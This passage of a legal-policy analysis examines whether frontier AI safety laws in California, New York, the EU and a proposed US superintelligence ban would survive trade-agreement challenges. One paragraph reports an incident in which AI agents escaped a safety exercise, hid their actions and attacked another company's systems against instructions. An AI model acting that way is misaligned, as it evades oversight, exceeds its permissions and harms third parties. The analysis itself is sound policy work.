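| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Similar, but with reports due within 72 hours |
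| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026; not passed | A capability limit for the ban; 10²⁵ operations for the pause | No superintelligence; federal approval for advanced AI |

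### Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter bill from the previous year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Any frontier developer must publish a report before releasing a new model. Large developers also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

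New York's law is similar. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has passed a frontier law that starts in 2027.

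A trading partner would struggle to show that these laws breach a digital trade agreement. The section reproduced in New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires an incident report to contain little more than a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and whether the company was using the model internally, none of which reveals source code. Developers register through a website, so they do not need an office in New York.

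A company might still complain that a published safety framework gives away trade secrets. California lets developers redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. That exemption limits public access to the reports, but it also removes one of the few trade arguments against requiring them.

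### When a state law becomes a federal problem

A treaty normally binds a country's whole territory, so the United States is responsible to its trading partners for California's laws, and Canada for Quebec's. The GATS expressly covers measures by regional and local governments, as do the services chapters of the USMCA and the CPTPP. The United States reserved existing state laws that did not conform to the USMCA's services rules, but that reservation cannot protect a law passed in 2025.

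The state law must also affect trade. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It therefore reaches a developer in Toronto whose model serves New Yorkers, and Canada could complain if New York treated that developer worse than an American one. Under the USMCA, a panel would compare the developer with the best-treated American company in the same state, so Canada could not win by pointing out that New York allows only three days for an incident report while California allows 15.

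As in the gambling case, the complainant would have to identify each state law and prove that it breaches the treaty. Even if Canada won, New York's law would remain valid. The American statute implementing the USMCA allows only the federal government to ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the agreement. The federal government could bring such a case, persuade New York to change the law, or accept retaliation. Canada could aim that retaliation at any American export, so New York's law might hurt manufacturers in other states, such as Texas.

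Ottawa would have even less control over a province. Under a 1937 constitutional ruling, signing a treaty does not give the Canadian Parliament power over the provincial matters it covers. If Quebec passed a frontier AI law within its own powers and Canada lost a trade case over it, the federal government might have to negotiate with Quebec before Canada could comply.

### Mandatory risk assessment and safeguards

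Article 55 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the American state laws, because it regulates what developers do about risks as well as what they disclose. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can try to show that its model does not belong in this category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

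Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can do all this on its own computers, without moving data to Europe or giving officials its code. Article 55 probably does not breach digital trade agreements, but the Commission's separate power to demand access under Article 92 could breach some of them.

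If the United States complained, it would most likely claim unequal treatment under the GATS, because many of the covered developers are American. Even if the United States proved unequal treatment, the EU would have a fairly good defence. Article 55 does not bar a company from the market merely for reaching the threshold. Developers may follow a code of practice or show that another method works equally well, which makes it harder for a complainant to identify a less restrictive rule with the same effect.

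The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An order against one model after a failed test would look like ordinary product safety enforcement. If officials recalled every model above a certain size because they believed none could be made safe, the EU would in effect have banned such models.

### Licences, pauses and bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence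 had enough staff and clear rules.

After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January.

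Suppose the bill became law and Canada challenged it on behalf of a Toronto company. Canada would first have to show that the United States had opened the relevant service to foreign suppliers. The United States made broad GATS commitments on computer services, but they date from the 1990s and a panel would have to decide whether they cover a general AI system.

If Canada challenged a US limit on AI capability, it would cite the gambling ruling, which treated a complete prohibition as a quota of zero. The United States could answer that it had not limited the number of suppliers. Anyone could sell as many AI services as they liked within the capability limit, just as a rule requiring brakes does not limit how many companies can sell cars. The Appellate Body never drew a general line between limits on quantity and rules about quality, so both arguments are open. Canada's is somewhat stronger,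 because a supplier could make a superintelligent service comply only by turning it into a different service.

The pause would be harder to defend as a quality rule if it also kept new foreign models out of the American market. A developer with a perfect safety record would have to wait as long as a careless one, because no department would yet exist to approve either. The number of permitted new suppliers would be zero during the pause.

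A licence open to any competent company is not a quota, but its conditions can breach other duties. If a "charter" required the Toronto company to incorporate in the United States, it would probably breach the USMCA's ban on local presence requirements. It might also breach the market access article, which forbids some requirements to use a particular type of legal entity. The department could avoid both claims by granting charters to foreign companies without requiring US incorporation. Requiring source code for approval would create a further problem, because a demand made of every applicant before sale may not count as a "specific" inspection.

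Congress has also considered a less restrictive design. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for testing at the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A required test would be easier to distinguish from a quota, if models could pass it.

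### How to prove that a law prevents a catastrophe

A government that needs an exception for one of these laws would probably invoke the one for protecting human life. It could also invoke public order, since *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar of their bill, included the overthrow of the US government among the dangers. A panel would readily accept that preventing mass deaths is an aim of the highest importance, but proving that the law contributes to that aim would be difficult.

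Under the ruling on Brazilian tyres, a government may rely on a measure's expected effects, whether or not it quantifies them. Suppose officials estimate that AI misuse has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, and a safeguard that cut the chance by a tenth would prevent 100 of them. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the same safeguard would prevent an average of one death a year. There have been no AI pandemics to show which estimate is closer, so a panel would instead examine the evidence for each step in the government's reasoning.

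The government would have to show that models have dangerous abilities, or will soon have them. It would then need to explain how those abilities could lead to a disaster in practice, and why its law would make that less likely.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face helps with the first of these tasks. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise to look for answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it broke their supervisors' instructions. This is direct evidence that AI systems can evade human control and attack another company's computers, but it doesn't show that such an escape would kill anyone.

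There is also evidence that the danger could grow quickly. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A government could use the estimate to argue that it must act before the first disaster. A complainant would reply that faster progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence about something as open-ended as permanently escaping human control.

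The evidence on biological weapons is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial did not test what experts could do with them. In September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons.

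A regulator could cite the lower threshold as a warning from a company with commercial reasons not to exaggerate the danger to officials, while a complainant could cite the higher one as proof that the worst scenario remains hypothetical. Neither finding would settle a case. After the asbestos ruling, a panel should accept a respected minority opinion about danger, so the regulator would not need every study to agree. But a panel following the ruling on Mexico's corn decree would still expect the regulator to discuss the novice trial openly and explain why stronger models might give a different result.

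Governments are likely to neglect the last step, the effect of the law itself. Under New York's reporting duty, for example, a loss of control or the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. A duty triggered mainly by injuries would leave out many near misses, from which aviation regulators learn a great deal. The Hugging Face attack, which is not known to have injured anyone, might have to qualify under another part of the definition. If New York ever needed an exception, it could prove a larger contribution by also requiring reports of serious near misses.

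A ban has a simpler connection to its aim, because a system that nobody builds cannot escape. But a pandemic caused by a model in another country would still spread to the United States. Casar told reporters that some people, including in the tech industry, objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. This objection weakens but doesn't defeat the claim that a national ban would remove most of the risk, because a measure can make a material contribution without solving the whole problem. The bill would also direct American officials to seek agreements with other countries.

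The bill's breadth would be harder to defend. It also bans any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include a capacity to automate AI research, deceive people or help design certain weapons. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If they are right, the ban would apply to products already on sale. It would restrict trade severely, and the United States would have to show that each trait was dangerous enough to justify removing every system that had it. That would be very difficult for deception, since a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive people.

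### The alternatives a complainant would propose

The best alternative for Canada to propose in its case against the American ban might be a milder law of the same kind, with licences instead of the ban, or compulsory tests instead of licences. Canada could also quote Casar, who has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The United States would have to show that this narrower ban left open other routes to the same catastrophe. It could try to show this for systems that help people make biological weapons, but probably not for all six traits.

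Transparency is another candidate. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring developers to be open, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a sensible reason to start with laws like SB 53, but a published plan does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A government that has chosen to prevent such releases could answer that transparency alone offers less protection.

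Voluntary commitments restrict trade the least, but a company can drop its promise when a competitor gets ahead, which is when the promise matters most. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". A complainant would need to show that companies had kept their promises under commercial pressure and that those promises covered every developer the law covers.

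Liability law would make developers pay for the harm they cause, which works well when courts can identify who is responsible and that developer can afford the damages. But a developer with $10 billion in assets loses the same $10 billion whether its model causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. Compulsory insurance could help with accidents of moderate size, but compensation cannot undo thousands of deaths. A panel would probably accept that liability is a poor substitute for prevention in the cases these laws address.

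Accepting foreign evaluations is a more serious alternative. As with audits, Canada would struggle to justify repeating tests that American officials had already run on the same version of a model. It could still ask for extra tests on risks specific to Canada, such as attacks on its power grid, or refuse results it could not check. Canada would have less to accept under the American state laws, because they require developers to publish plans and reports but do not set up government testing. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a national programme whose results the United States could ask its partners to recognise.

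On this evidence, a government could probably defend compulsory assessment for the most capable models. A licence would have a reasonable chance if it were open to foreign companies, relied on tests a model could pass and let officials accept equivalent foreign tests. A ban might also be defensible if it covered only systems that had demonstrated catastrophic abilities and that no known safeguard could control. The present bill, with its list of precursor traits, would probably fail the necessity test.

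### Thresholds that catch mostly American companies

New York's rules for developers with more than $500 million in revenue mostly burden American companies, and few people would suspect the state of protecting foreign competitors. A Canadian law with the same threshold could look like an attempt to protect Canadian developers from American ones.

Suppose Canada copied New York's thresholds and found that they covered six American developers, one Chinese developer and no Canadian ones. The United States would argue that the law changed the conditions of competition in favour of Canadian companies. Canada could reply that two American states had chosen the same thresholds for safety reasons. That would be good evidence that the thresholds weren't designed to favour Canadian companies, but it wouldn't prove that they measure risk accurately. The United States could also argue that Canada had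 a reason to adopt them once it saw that they would cover no Canadian company.

The computing threshold is easier to connect with risk, because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable. The connection is imperfect, since better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Canada should therefore review the threshold regularly and exempt a developer from the duties if it shows that its model lacks the dangerous abilities.

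Revenue is a very poor indicator of how dangerous a company's model is. A start-up with $50 million in sales whose model helps people make pathogens is more dangerous than a company with $5 billion in sales whose model is harmless. Canada could explain that small companies cannot afford the same paperwork, but that reason concerns cost rather than safety, which is the weakness that defeated exemptions in earlier WTO cases.

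New York's law partly avoids this problem. It requires all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, to report critical incidents and publish reports on their models, but only large ones must register and publish a safety framework. A Canadian law could go further by requiring every developer above the computing threshold to test its models and fix dangerous faults, and using revenue only to decide how long the documents must be. Small Canadian developers would then have the same safety duties as large American ones.

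### Security exceptions

A government might try to avoid the necessity test by invoking national security. The WTO's security exception, which is almost identical in the GATT and the GATS, lets a member judge what is necessary, but only in circumstances involving nuclear materials, military supplies, war or another emergency in international relations.

The United States argues that each government alone decides whether it may use the essential security exception, so a panel cannot review its choice. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues) reports that every WTO panel to consider this argument has rejected it. The first did so in 2019 in Russia – Traffic in Transit, a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel left Russia to judge what was necessary but decided for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia won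 because its relations with Ukraine had plainly broken down after the events of 2014.

Panels have read the emergency requirement strictly. *Digital Economy and National Security* (Peng 2023) describes a 2022 ruling on American steel tariffs that required an emergency to be at least comparable to a war in its gravity for international relations. Peng doubts that everyday cyber threats would qualify, because they are routine and may last indefinitely. The risk of a future AI catastrophe has the same problem. The government must also show a plausible link between its measure and its security interests. At the WTO, a country could perhaps defend a ban on AI that helps people build nuclear weapons by arguing that the ban relates to nuclear materials, but a general ban on superintelligence would fit none of the listed circumstances in peacetime.

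The CPTPP and the USMCA give parties much more latitude. Article 29.2 of the CPTPP and Article 32.2 of the USMCA let a party apply measures it considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests, without listing the circumstances in which it may do so. Peng calls such clauses open-ended. A Canadian ban on models that give expert help with biological weapons would easily fall within them.

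It is less certain that the claim would be exempt from all review by a panel. Under a footnote in the trade agreement between Korea and the United States, a panel must find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. The CPTPP and the USMCA have no such footnote, so a complainant could argue that their panels may at least check whether a government acted in good faith. Even then, Canada would have to show only a plausible connection between the ban and its security.

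Security is therefore a stronger defence than public policy for measures against weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over powerful systems, provided that the dispute arises under one of these two agreements. It is especially useful when officials have secret test results that would teach other people how to misuse a model. A panel applying the ordinary necessity test would expect to see this evidence, but the security clauses let a government withhold information if disclosing it would harm its security. Peng observes that hostile governments are unlikely to show each other their intelligence. The security defence is also especially useful when a government wants to restrict models from one hostile country, which would be hard to defend under a clause against unjustified discrimination.

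The exception does not fit the rest of AI law well. Hiring-bias audits and summaries of the books in a training collection have no plausible connection with national defence. A government that invoked the exception for either would give a panel reason to examine whether it was acting in good faith.

Describing every AI rule as a security measure would also encourage other countries to do the same. Kho and colleagues warn that if more countries adopt the American position, they could use it to shield any measure from WTO scrutiny. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, citing national security, although the two countries are military allies. If Canada used that justification for all its AI rules, it would find it harder to object when the United States excluded Canadian AI companies on the same ground.

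Security claims are also hard to separate from commercial ambition. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump described AI as a race and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. If his government barred foreign models as a security threat, their developers would reasonably suspect that the ban was meant to help the United States win that race.

Peng suggests that a shared definition of critical infrastructure could help panels recognise genuine security claims about cyber risks. For frontier AI, governments could agree on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and invoke the security exception only for those. A country could then credibly object if a trading partner invoked the exception to justify a tariff on its steel or a ban on its chatbots.
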